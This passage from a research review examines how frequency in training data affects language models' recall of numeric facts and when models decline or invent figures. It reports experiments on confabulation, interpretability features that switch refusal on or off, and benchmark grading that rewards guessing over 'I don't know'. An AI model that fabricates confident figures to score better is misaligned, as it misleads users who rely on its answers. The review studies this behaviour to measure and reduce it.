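- Each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, with only one way to write it.
- The training text contains no errors.
- Questions come up as often in testing as they do in the training text.
- The model is close to calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in practice if the training text contains mistakes or the test questions differ from it. A test that deliberately focuses on reserves and small companies covers missing facts more often than the text does, so the error rate could be far above s.

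Statistics violate the assumption of randomness, because a model can estimate some missing figures from neighbouring cells. Tables also violate the assumption that statements are independent, because each one adds hundreds of cells at once. If the training text contains 20 copies of one season's table and no copy of another's, hardly any cell appears exactly once, so the share of singletons would greatly underestimate the share of cells that are missing.

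*Innovation* (2026) separates two claims that people often merge. The first is that a calibrated model must make some false statements, and the second is that the rate of false statements roughly equals the probability of facts missing from the training text. Under a weaker set of assumptions, the 2023 proof guarantees nothing once the training text is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements. This is more likely to be a problem for rebound totals, which have a limited range, than for long sentences with many false variants.

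The bound is also hard to calculate for a real model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown. Kalai and colleagues suggest estimating their version of miscalibration by comparing how often high-probability responses occur in training samples and in the model's own output. A tester could do this for OLMo, whose training text is public, but not for most closed models.

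### Storage, interference and forgetting

Limited storage may be one reason a model fails to recall facts stated in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), whom Smith and colleagues cite, estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when it sees each fact many times in training, and about 1 bit with fewer exposures.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits. Suppose the NBA's history comes to 30,000 player-seasons with 20 statistics each, and each statistic takes 10 bits, enough to distinguish about 1,000 values. The whole table would take 6 million bits, or 0.04% of the model's capacity. It would easily fit, although everything else the model learns from its training text must also fit in that capacity. The model's failure to recall a reserve's rebounds therefore has more to do with how rarely the figure appeared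 in training than with a lack of room.

Smith and colleagues propose *interference* as the mechanism. A model has to represent far more facts than it has independent directions, so the representations overlap, which is called *superposition*. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up a little of the others. If the directions are random in a space of N dimensions, two facts typically overlap by about 1/√N. In their account, a fact's own signal grows stronger with its frequency, and the model recalls the fact only if this signal exceeds the interference.

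Quadrupling the model size N halves the background. If a fact's signal is proportional to its frequency, the model can then recall facts half as common as before. If frequency also falls off with an exponent of 1.23, as measured for OpenAlex concepts, the model can recall about 76% more facts. Model size therefore has to grow faster than the number of facts recalled.

This account fits the data, but other accounts might fit it too. Smith and colleagues present it as a motivation for the formula, not a derivation, and they chose the S-shaped curve partly because it is convenient and keeps scores between 0 and 1.

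A model can also forget facts during training. Every document changes the same weights, so later documents on other subjects can overwrite what the model learned from a rare document. In the Apple paper *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues tried to protect rare facts from being overwritten. They sorted 3.2 billion training documents by subject and gave each subject its own block of extra parameters. Only documents on that subject change the block, and the model loads the matching block when it answers a question.

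One test used the atomic numbers of the chemical elements, dividing the elements into five groups by how often each appears in the training text. In the rarest group, a standard model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right, and with the added memory it got 83%.

That is a large gain, but less overwriting may not explain all of it. The model loaded only about 10% more parameters for each question, but the memory blocks contained 21 billion parameters in total, and the model had trained on another 1.1 trillion tokens. More storage or more exposures could have produced some of the improvement. Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from a different developer, scored 97% over all the elements with no added memory, so a model of this size can learn the numbers without a special design.

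Atomic numbers are also easier to get right than sports statistics. Every periodic table lists even the least familiar elements, which probably include many of the heaviest, whose numbers run consecutively up to 118. Someone who knows only that an element is one of the 15 heaviest has a 7% chance of guessing its number.

### Mentions of the entity and exposures of the fact

An entity's fame seems to help little with facts that the training text rarely states. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents that mention the question's entity, or with the number that mention the answer. The joint counts by Gottesman and colleagues suggest the same. However, accuracy on such rare facts is low for famous and obscure entities alike, so any remaining effect of fame is hard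 to detect.

This suggests that when a star and a reserve appear in the same table, a model recalls the star's figures better mostly because game reports and articles repeat them. If both players' rebound totals appear only in the table, the model may recall them about equally well. A star's obscure statistics, such as turnovers in one season, would be a good test of this.

Fame can raise measured accuracy by improving the model's estimates, even when the model recalls none of the figures it was asked for. Suppose a scorer accepts any revenue within 2% of the true figure. For an obscure company, the model's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 15%, so about 11% of them pass by chance. For a famous company, the model has stored the revenues of the years on either side, which reduces its typical error to 5%, and about 31% pass. Accuracy nearly triples without any recall of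 the requested figures. Researchers studying frequency therefore have to report exact matches or correct for a chance rate that rises with fame.

Accuracy also depends on which name the question uses for the subject. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, changing only the subject's name. They took the alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Conversely, it gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, the name he played under.

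Pseudonyms, initials and other different names affected the result much more often than changes in spelling or punctuation, which seldom did. Company name changes are therefore a problem for tests on old revenue. Altria was called Philip Morris in 1997, so a model may have stored that year's revenue mainly under the old name.

Nishida and colleagues then compared how well accuracy was predicted by the frequency of the name used in the question and by the entity's total frequency under all its names. When the question used the main Wikipedia name, Pythia-12B's accuracy correlated at 0.15 with the entity's frequency, controlling for the name's. The name's frequency had almost no correlation with accuracy, controlling for the entity's. When the question used an alternative name, the correlations were 0.15 for the entity's frequency and 0.06 for the name's. Mentions under one name therefore seem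 to help only partly with questions that use another. A tester should count mentions under every name and, for entities with several names, ask the question in more than one way.

These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in whether answers are right, and even the 0.4 for davinci-003 accounts for about 16%. The curves in studies of frequency are smooth because they average hundreds of questions. Frequency can predict that a model will do worse on reserve players than on stars, but it poorly predicts whether the model will recall a particular reserve's total.

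### Experiments that vary the training

Entity frequency might correlate with accuracy without causing it. For example, famous companies also have longer histories and cleaner data, and more people write about them in plain sentences. Training experiments can help separate these explanations.

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) further trained three existing models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places, some common and some rare in an open pretraining collection. After each pass through the articles, the models answered ten questions about each person or place. An entity counted as learned if the average score on its questions was at least 60%.

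The models kept getting better at predicting the articles' text, but their recall of facts rose and fell. They repeatedly learned and forgot the common entities and hardly ever learned the rare ones. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that earlier frequency is the strongest predictor of whether a model acquires new facts. Their average scores give a different impression:

| Model | Common entities, before and at best | Gain | Rare entities, before and at best | Gain |
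|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% to 56% | 7 points | 33% to 42% | 9 points |
| Llama 8B | 60% to 63% | 3 points | 44% to 47% | 3 points |
| Llama 1B | 38% to 50% | 12 points | 22% to 33% | 11 points |

Accuracy rose about as much for rare entities as for common ones with the extra training. It started about 16 points lower for rare entities, so fewer of them passed 60%. The models knew less about rare entities beforehand, but these averages don't show that the models learned new facts about them more slowly.

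Extra exposures did not reliably help either. When the smallest model was trained on the 100 main articles for 100 passes in one run, its recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. This doesn't contradict the benefit of exposures found elsewhere, because repeating a small set of documents in later training is very different from including a fact in many places in the pretraining data. But it does mean that training a model repeatedly on a table doesn't guarantee that the model will recall it.

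Chan and colleagues changed how often entities appeared in the training data. They trained small, 163-million-parameter models to compare pairs of entities, for instance to say whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo 2's training text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that always picks the country mentioned more often would wrongly answer France.

Early in training, the small models favored the more familiar country. They then tended to pick whichever country came first or last in the question, and only later chose by area. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the preference for familiar countries became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Uneven frequency therefore affects how models of this size answer, although the selected text also differed in subject matter.

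The larger OLMo 2 models went through similar phases, but the researchers could only observe them. At the earliest public checkpoint, the 32-billion-parameter model mostly chose the more frequent entity in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lesser entity, where that choice is usually wrong. The model had learned to compare countries by area by about 400 billion training tokens, which the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions never did.

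A model that prefers familiar names will often be right when asked to compare two players or companies, so the less famous name should be the correct answer in half of the questions. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was the more familiar one, so the bias can persist after a model has learned the task.

### National statistics

Countries are well suited to testing whether frequency affects recall of numbers, because official agencies publish the same indicators for nearly all of them. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) compared models' recall of national statistics and found systematic geographic differences, which Smith and colleagues consider consistent with an effect of frequency. The gap between Nigeria and the UK or US in *NaijaFacts* is also consistent with such an effect.

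Geography is only an indirect measure of frequency, though. Countries with fewer mentions often have less frequent surveys and larger revisions, so a model may recall a genuine figure that differs from the answer key. Some of their statistics may also be harder to guess. If a country's inflation swings between 5% and 30%, guessing a typical value will seldom be close, whereas a guess of 2% will often be nearly right for a country with stable prices.

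Chan and colleagues counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo 2's training text, which would allow a sharper test. Researchers could ask OLMo 2 about national statistics and check whether its accuracy rises with these counts within each region and income group. If accuracy varies by region but not with the counts, data quality or ease of estimation would be the better explanation.

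### What counts for numeric cells would add

None of these studies measures how accuracy on a numeric cell changes with how often the model's training text states its value. The atomic-number test comes closest, but it counts mentions of each element rather than statements of its atomic number.

A study could take several thousand season totals, find how often OLMo 2's training text mentions each player and states each total, and ask the model for the totals closed-book. The researchers could then fit

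log-odds of an exact match = a + b log₁₀(1 + exposures) + c log₁₀(1 + mentions).

If b is 1.5, going from 9 exposures to 99 with the same number of mentions raises the log-odds by 1.5, which would raise an accuracy of 20% to about 53%. If c is close to zero, fame helps only because people repeat famous players' figures more often. Accuracy in cells with no exposures would give the chance rate, and the researchers should check whether it rises with fame, as it did in the revenue example.

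The study would need cells for which mentions of the player and exposures to the figure diverge. Scott Skiles was never an All-Star, but articles still repeat his NBA record of 30 assists in one game, set in 1990. They rarely mention his turnovers that season. Comparing many such pairs, each drawn from a single player's statistics, would hold fame constant. To hold exposures constant, the study could compare a star's figures with a reserve's when both appear only in the same tables.

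The results would also show whether recall of numbers rises along an S-shaped curve like the one for references, and roughly how many exposures a model needs before exact recall becomes likely. These findings would be correlational, because numbers that appear more often may also appear in clearer wording or more prominent places on the page. To show that extra exposures cause recall, researchers would have to train models with a controlled number of exposures.

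## When a model answers, declines or invents a figure

Entity frequency helps predict whether a model can recall a figure, but it is less useful for predicting what the model does when it can't. The model may decline, estimate or confabulate, depending on its post-training and instructions as well as the facts it has stored.

An experiment by Kotawala separates whether a model answers from whether it has stored the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 40 questions about the monthly US stock-market return, and their answers correlated with the true values at 0.99 and 0.91, respectively. When Kotawala added one line to the system message to discourage such answers, both models declined all 40 questions. Kotawala then pressed for an answer in six ways for each month, but Opus still declined every time and Sonnet gave only one figure in 240 attempts. The models' weights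 were the same throughout, so these refusals aren't evidence that the models hadn't stored the returns.

It helps to split a model's score into two parts:

share of questions answered correctly = share answered × accuracy when answering.

A model can score 20% by answering a quarter of the questions and getting 80% of those right, or by answering all of them and getting 80% wrong. The cautious model gives five wrong figures per 100 questions, while the other gives 80.

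### Company revenue from 1980 to 2022

In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked for the annual revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the US, one financial year at a time, for a total of 197,011 questions. The questions were plainly worded and did not tell the model that it could decline or that it had to give a number. A program sorted each answer into one of three groups: within 10% of the true revenue, further off, or no number. A manual check of 100 GPT answers about 2010 found that the program had sorted all of them correctly, and that 15 contained no revenue figure.

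Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, gave a figure within 10% for 54% of companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995. To measure the effect of a company's size, Shah and colleagues fitted this formula separately for correct answers and for wrong figures:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b log₁₀(market value) + an adjustment for the year.

A tenfold larger market value multiplies the odds by eᵇ. For Llama 3 70B, b is 1.009 for correct answers and 0.191 for wrong figures, which gives the multipliers in the second row:

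| Model | Odds of a correct answer | Odds of a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

When a model declines less often, correct answers and wrong figures can both become more common. For example, training text mentions large companies more than small ones, so the model recalls more of their revenues, but it also attempts more questions about them whose answers it hasn't stored.

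Market value is only a proxy for fame, and part of its effect came from differences in which companies were listed each year. Among the 430 companies that were listed in every year, the multiplier for correct answers fell from 2.7 to 2.2 for Llama 3 70B and from 2.5 to 2.0 for GPT-4o. Other measures of attention, such as the number of small investors who held the shares, were also associated with more correct answers. A Bloomberg score of interest from professional investors had the weakest association. It compares each company's news readership with that of the previous month, so it reflects sudden interest more than lasting fame.

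### Three ways to count wrong figures

Shah and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about the companies they know better. Whether that is true depends on the denominator. Suppose that Llama 3 70B gets 20% of questions about a smaller company right, gives a wrong figure for 30% and gives no number for 50%. (These starting values are invented.) Applying the multipliers of 2.7 and 1.2 to the odds gives the results for a company worth ten times as much:

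| Measure | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 20% | 41% |
| No number, out of all questions | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 30% | 34% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 38% | 58% |
| Wrong, out of figures given | 60% | 46% |

The regression as published measures wrong figures as a share of all questions, and that share rises slightly. Shah and colleagues' chart of hallucination by year measures them as a share of only the questions the model failed, and that share rises steeply when the model declines less. But the last row is the relevant one for someone who has just received a figure, and in this example a figure for the larger company is more likely to be right.

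The 10% tolerance is a bigger problem for studying recall. The chance rate at that tolerance is about 50%, so the answers marked correct will include many estimates. Those marked wrong will include some good estimates that were off by 12%, and some figures recalled accurately from a different fiscal year or a restated report.

Shah and colleagues repeated their analysis of GPT-4o with tolerances of 5% and 20%, and the effect of market value barely changed. This supports their finding about company size, but it doesn't show that the model recalled the figures. For the oldest data, their published coefficients suggest that it didn't. They imply success rates of about 3%, 7% and 12% at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% for a company worth $1 billion in the regression's baseline year (apparently 1980). Success roughly doubles each time the tolerance doubles, as it would if the answers were scattered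 estimates. If GPT-4o had been recalling exact revenues, most of its successes would have fallen within 5%. Recall may well be more common for revenues from recent years, and reporting exact matches would show how much more common.

In a small test on sport in the same paper, Shah and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B how many points teams in Spain's top two football divisions finished with in each season from 1980 to 2020, and counted answers within 5% as correct. The odds of a correct answer were about 23 times lower for the second division than for the first, and fell by about 5% for each place further down the table. Accuracy was also higher for later seasons, though a rule change may account for some of that. Spain gave two points for a win until 1995 and three afterwards, so a model could have remembered an old season's wins and draws and still given the wrong total.

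### How a familiar name can release a model from declining

Why would a model attempt a question about a large company when it hasn't stored the answer? One explanation is that it responds to the company's name more than to the particular figure. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found evidence for this inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. Their method had four steps:

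1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the entities in between.
2. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a sum of a few *features*. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of possible hidden states.
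3. They gave each feature a score, which was the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones. A perfect detector of known entities would score 1.
4. They ranked the features by their score on their worst category, to find ones that worked for players, films, cities and songs alike.

One of the best features activated on names such as LeBron James. Another activated on the invented player Wilson Brown and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

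Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect the model's behavior by changing the hidden state directly. They replaced x, the hidden state at the end of the name, with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost every time. When they edited the weights so that the model could no longer use this direction, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown.

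The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also very strong, with the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. The experiments show that these features can control whether a model declines, but not how much they do so in ordinary use.

The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall by reducing the *attention* that later parts of the network give to the name. The model normally uses that attention to retrieve facts about the entity. An unfamiliar-looking name might therefore stop a model from recalling a figure it has stored, as well as making it more likely to decline.

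In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a made-up name, and the model apologized and declined to answer. "Can't answer" features appeared to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and the unfamiliar name strengthened them. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features linked to him activated features for known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features during the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport.

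The same study includes a natural error of this kind. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. When asked about a less famous researcher, the model answered that it didn't know, without any intervention. The evidence is incomplete, because strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Other parts of the network must also matter.

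The same thing could easily happen with statistics. Scott Skiles's name is familiar because of his record for assists, so a model asked for his turnovers in one season may not decline. If it answers without having stored the total, it will probably confabulate one.

Kotawala's results fit this account. Opus 4.7 gave figures for 39 of 40 months of the *momentum factor*, the return on recently rising shares minus the return on recently falling ones. Only one figure was within 0.25 percentage points of the true value, about as many as guessing would produce. The questions named Fama and French, two economists whose market data is well known, and those familiar names may have been enough to prompt an answer. Nobody has checked the model's internal features on these questions, so this explanation remains a guess.

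Models have some information about whether a particular answer is likely to be right. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, just before the answer begins, that also activates on text about undisclosed or unknown facts. When one correct and one incorrect answer were compared, the feature identified the incorrect one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. They left basketball players out of this test because the model declined almost every question about them.

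A test with sports tables could show how much a player's name affects whether a model answers. A tester could ask for many stars' points and turnovers and let the model decline. If the model answers both kinds of question equally often but gets only the points right, its decision to answer probably depends mainly on the name. If it declines more of the turnover questions, it must be taking the individual table cell into account.

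### Invented financial series

An invented series makes a good control because no training text can contain its values. Kotawala made up five names, such as the "Gleason-Zeta volatility-conditioned residual factor", and asked eight models for each one's return in 12 different months. The models from Anthropic declined every time, and the others almost never did:

| Developer | Model | Figures given, out of 60 |
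|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 nano | 60 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 60 |

In total, Anthropic's models declined 180 times out of 180, and the other models gave a figure 295 times out of 300. General ability doesn't explain the difference. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model tested, recalled the real stock-market return much less accurately than GPT-5.4 did, yet it declined every invented series. Kotawala attributes the difference to how each developer trains its models to decline, which is the most plausible explanation.

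The wording of the questions may have made the contrast larger. Models were told to give a signed percentage "and nothing else", so declining meant disobeying an instruction. The test may have measured how each model chooses between following the format and admitting ignorance. In Corvi's cricket test, which allowed "no answer", OpenAI models left most of the questions unanswered. Repeating the invented-series test with that option would show how much of the difference remains.

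The 480 answers are also less independent than they look, because they come from only five names. Declining to answer about an invented series doesn't mean a model will decline whenever it lacks a figure. Haiku 4.5 answered all 120 questions in the main test of the real market return and got only 12% of them within 0.25 points. Training may have taught it to decline unfamiliar names without teaching it to detect when it lacks a value for a familiar one.

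A refusal can also depend on what a series is called. Llama 3.1 8B, which Kotawala did not test on the invented series, declined every question about the real market return under its Fama–French name. It answered all 40 questions about the S&P 500, which moves almost identically, but only one of its figures was within 0.25 points, so better knowledge of the S&P 500 doesn't explain the difference.

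Dates can prompt refusals too. Opus answered 57% of the questions about the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026, and Sonnet answered 21%, while both answered nearly all of those about earlier months. The figures they gave for the recent months were mostly close, so both models seem to have declined where they lacked the data. Opus did this better here than on the momentum factor, perhaps because it is easier to recognize that data may be lacking for a recent date than for a missing cell in a familiar series.

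### Why grading can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive to guess, which may help explain why so many models do it. Suppose two models have each stored the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The first declines the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right by luck and scores 64, despite giving 36 wrong answers. A developer choosing by score would pick the second model.

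"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for it, but its scoring guide could still rank an admission of ignorance below a flawed answer. Several of the benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which can mistake a confident wrong answer for a right one.

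They think new hallucination tests won't remove the incentive to guess if developers keep optimizing for the established benchmarks. They want those benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some school exams do. A model that knows the penalty can answer freely when it is small and decline when it is large, rather than having to guess how cautious to be. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing.

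The argument proves which strategy earns the most points, but not how strongly benchmarks influence training. All the developers in the invented-series test face roughly the same public benchmarks, but Anthropic's models declined, so developers can evidently train models to decline in some situations despite the incentive.

How well a penalty for wrong answers works also depends on how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. A model that overestimates its chances in this way would keep answering despite the penalty.

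The scheme also suits statistics less well than birthdays. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for the size of an error, so a revenue figure that is 3% too high is penalised as much as one that is ten times too high. "About $40 million, judging by the neighbouring years" is an honest and useful answer, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the scheme's three categories: correct, incorrect and "I don't know". A test on revenue could instead let the model give a range and award more points for narrower ranges that contain the true figure.

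### Accuracy and declining in current models

Many published results still include only accuracy. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a closed-book test of short factual questions, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can't tell from those figures whether Gemini 3 Pro answered the other 27.9% of questions incorrectly or declined to answer them.

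*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports the two separately. This benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, covers fields such as business, law and health. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. The yearly chart for company revenue uses the same denominator. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining.

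Earlier in 2026, the top-ranked model depended on the measure. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had recorded, 57%, but a net score of only 20. It must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, and declined or partly answered only 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best net score, 33, with an accuracy of at most 56%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions most models could answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered about 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57%.

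The models with the lowest hallucination rates are two versions of Gemini 4, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is tiny and can't have stored much, so it almost certainly achieves this by declining most questions. A low hallucination rate is therefore not evidence that a model has stored many facts. These low rates do show that developers have made progress in getting models to decline. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) counted Llama 3.1 405B's rate of 51% among the lowest of any model.

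Which model is best depends on the cost of an error. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented cautious model that gets 50% of the questions right, 2% wrong and declines the rest. The score is the percentage right minus the penalty times the percentage wrong, using Kalai and colleagues' penalty of t/(1−t). (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for each error | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
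|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79 | 50 |
| 50% | 1 | 67 | 48 |
| 75% | 3 | 43 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | −29 | 32 |

At a threshold of 90%, Fable 5.2 would do worse than a model that declined every question and scored zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody told the model about that penalty, and it might have declined more often if someone had. Rounding in the published percentages also makes the last row uncertain by about ten points.

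*AA-Omniscience* has no separate category for statistics, and a model that declines sensibly on legal questions may still invent rebound totals. A tester can ask about every cell of a statistical table twice, in separate conversations. One version states a penalty for wrong answers and allows "I don't know", and the other requires a best guess. Suppose the model declines 200 revenue questions and, when it has to guess, gets 30 of them right to within 1%. With a chance rate of 5%, the correction for guessing gives (0.15 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 11%, so the model could recall roughly 21 of the revenues it declined to give.

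## What near misses reveal

A *near miss* is a wrong figure that is close to the true one in size, in digits or in its place in the table. A near miss can show how the model arrived at its answer. If a model gives exactly the 1996 revenue when asked about 1997, it has probably memorized the company's revenues and picked the wrong year. If it gives a round number in the right range, it may only have estimated.

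Suppose that two small companies reported these revenues, in thousands of dollars:

| Company | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 36,208 | 41,317 | 44,190 |
| Company B | 24,871 | 27,930 | 30,654 |

After an accounting correction, Company A restated its 1997 revenue as 35,902. A tester asks for its 1997 revenue as first reported, in thousands of dollars. Each of these wrong answers has a different probable origin:

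| Answer | Probable origin | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 41,300 | Rounding | Round the true figure to the same precision and see if it matches |
| 36,208 | Neighbouring cell (1996) | Count exact matches to neighbouring cells and compare with chance |
| 38,610 | Blend, halfway between the first and restated figures | Fit many answers to both published versions |
| 40,199 | Smoothing, here the average of 1996 and 1998 | Check whether answers vary less than the true figures and move with nearby years |
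| 41,817 | Altered digit | Count wrong answers that still have the right final digits |
| 41,317,000 | Wrong unit, dollars instead of thousands | Divide the answer by the truth and look for a conversion factor |

A single wrong answer rarely shows whether a model is recalling or guessing. A model could guess 40,199 without averaging anything, and it could have learned 43,117, which swaps two digits, from a web page that had the figure wrong. The tests therefore need many wrong answers, and each test needs a baseline for how often guessing would produce the same pattern.

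### How often guesses match a neighbour

Suppose that guesses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the table records figures in steps of h. The probability that a guess hits any one given value is then at most about

h / (σ√(2π)).

For monthly returns with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, recorded in steps of 0.01, the probability that a wrong answer matches a given neighbouring month's value by chance is at most 0.01/(4.5 × 2.507), or about 0.09%. It is that high only if the neighbouring value is at the peak of the curve, and the average is about 0.06%. With two neighbouring months per question, 200 wrong answers should contain fewer than 0.4 exact matches on average. Chance would produce five or more in about one test in 30,000.

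The baseline varies enormously between statistics:

| Figure | Spread of guesses (σ) | Step | Highest chance of matching one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of about $40 million | $6 million | $1,000 | 0.007% |
| Monthly return, two decimals | 4.5 points | 0.01 points | 0.09% |
| Monthly return, one decimal | 4.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.9% |
| Season rebounds | 40 | 1 | 1% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 38% |

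Frequent exact matches to neighbouring revenues or returns therefore suggest that the model memorized the data but retrieved the wrong entry, such as the figure for the wrong year. This mistake is plausible for revenue because annual reports usually print several years side by side. Closeness in size alone is much weaker evidence, since a guess at Company A's revenue would fall within 1% of the 1996 figure up to 5% of the time. For unemployment, even an exact match to the previous month's rate is almost no evidence of memorization.

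Measuring this baseline is safer than relying on the formula, as with the chance rate. The tester can count how often the same answers match cells that have similar values but no connection to the question, such as the revenues of unrelated companies of the same size. Kotawala ran a related check on Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about market returns by shuffling the series, which made close matches about 19 times rarer.

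The tester should also decide which neighbours to count before looking at the answers. If each neighbour has a 1% chance of matching, a list of 20 teammates, seasons and related statistics will match about 18% of pure guesses. GPT-3.5's invented rows of housing data were an extreme case, since almost every value occurred somewhere in the real file.

### An experiment with known exposures

For real statistics, nobody knows exactly what a closed model has stored. Kotawala avoided this problem by inventing a monthly series of 480 values for 1980–2019, drawn at random with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5. The values are independent, so knowing nearby months doesn't help to estimate a missing one.

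Kotawala then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on text that stated each value 0, 1, 5 or 20 times. Filler kept the total amount of text equal. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training went through the text eight times, so a value stated 20 times in the text appeared 160 times during training.

There were two tests on 30 of the months in the training text. In free generation, the model simply answered the question. In the ranking test, Kotawala calculated the average log-probability per token that the model gave to each of five candidates:

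- the true value
- the true value with its sign reversed
- the true value for an adjacent month
- a value from another invented series
- a random number between −10 and 10

A model with no knowledge of the series should rank the true value first about 20% of the time.

| Exposures | True value ranked first | Average rank of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.33 |
| 1 | 13% | 3.33 |
| 5 (average of four runs) | 67% | 1.48 |
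| 20 | 93% | 1.07 |

With 20 exposures, free generation gave the exact value for all 30 months. With five exposures, it mostly failed, even though the ranking test showed that the model had learned a lot. In the best of the four runs, the model ranked the true value first for 29 months but wrote it for only five. Across the four runs, the correlation between the written answers and the truth averaged 0.04.

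When the true value didn't rank first, the adjacent month's value usually did. In two of the runs with five exposures, this happened in 17 of 21 misses. If the four decoys had been equally likely to rank first, it would have happened in about five. Kotawala concludes that the model retrieves values by date but can't always distinguish one date from the next.

The ranking test can't fully establish that, because the adjacent month's value was the only decoy from the same series. A model that had learned which values belong to the series, but not their dates, would also rank it above the other decoys. Adding a value from ten years earlier as a decoy would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the losses show that the model had stored values from the series and attached them to the dates imperfectly.

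The experiment also shows how a standard score can hide this kind of error. Because the values are independent, if a model always answered with the next month's value, its answers would have a correlation of about zero with the true values, as if it had memorized nothing. Comparing its written answers with the values for neighbouring months would reveal the pattern.

The study is very small, with one invented series, a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 30 test months. Results also varied widely across the four runs with five exposures, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Kotawala presents the study as proof that exposure to dated figures can produce such recall, but not as evidence that large models learn statistics the same way during pretraining.

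### The year as a key

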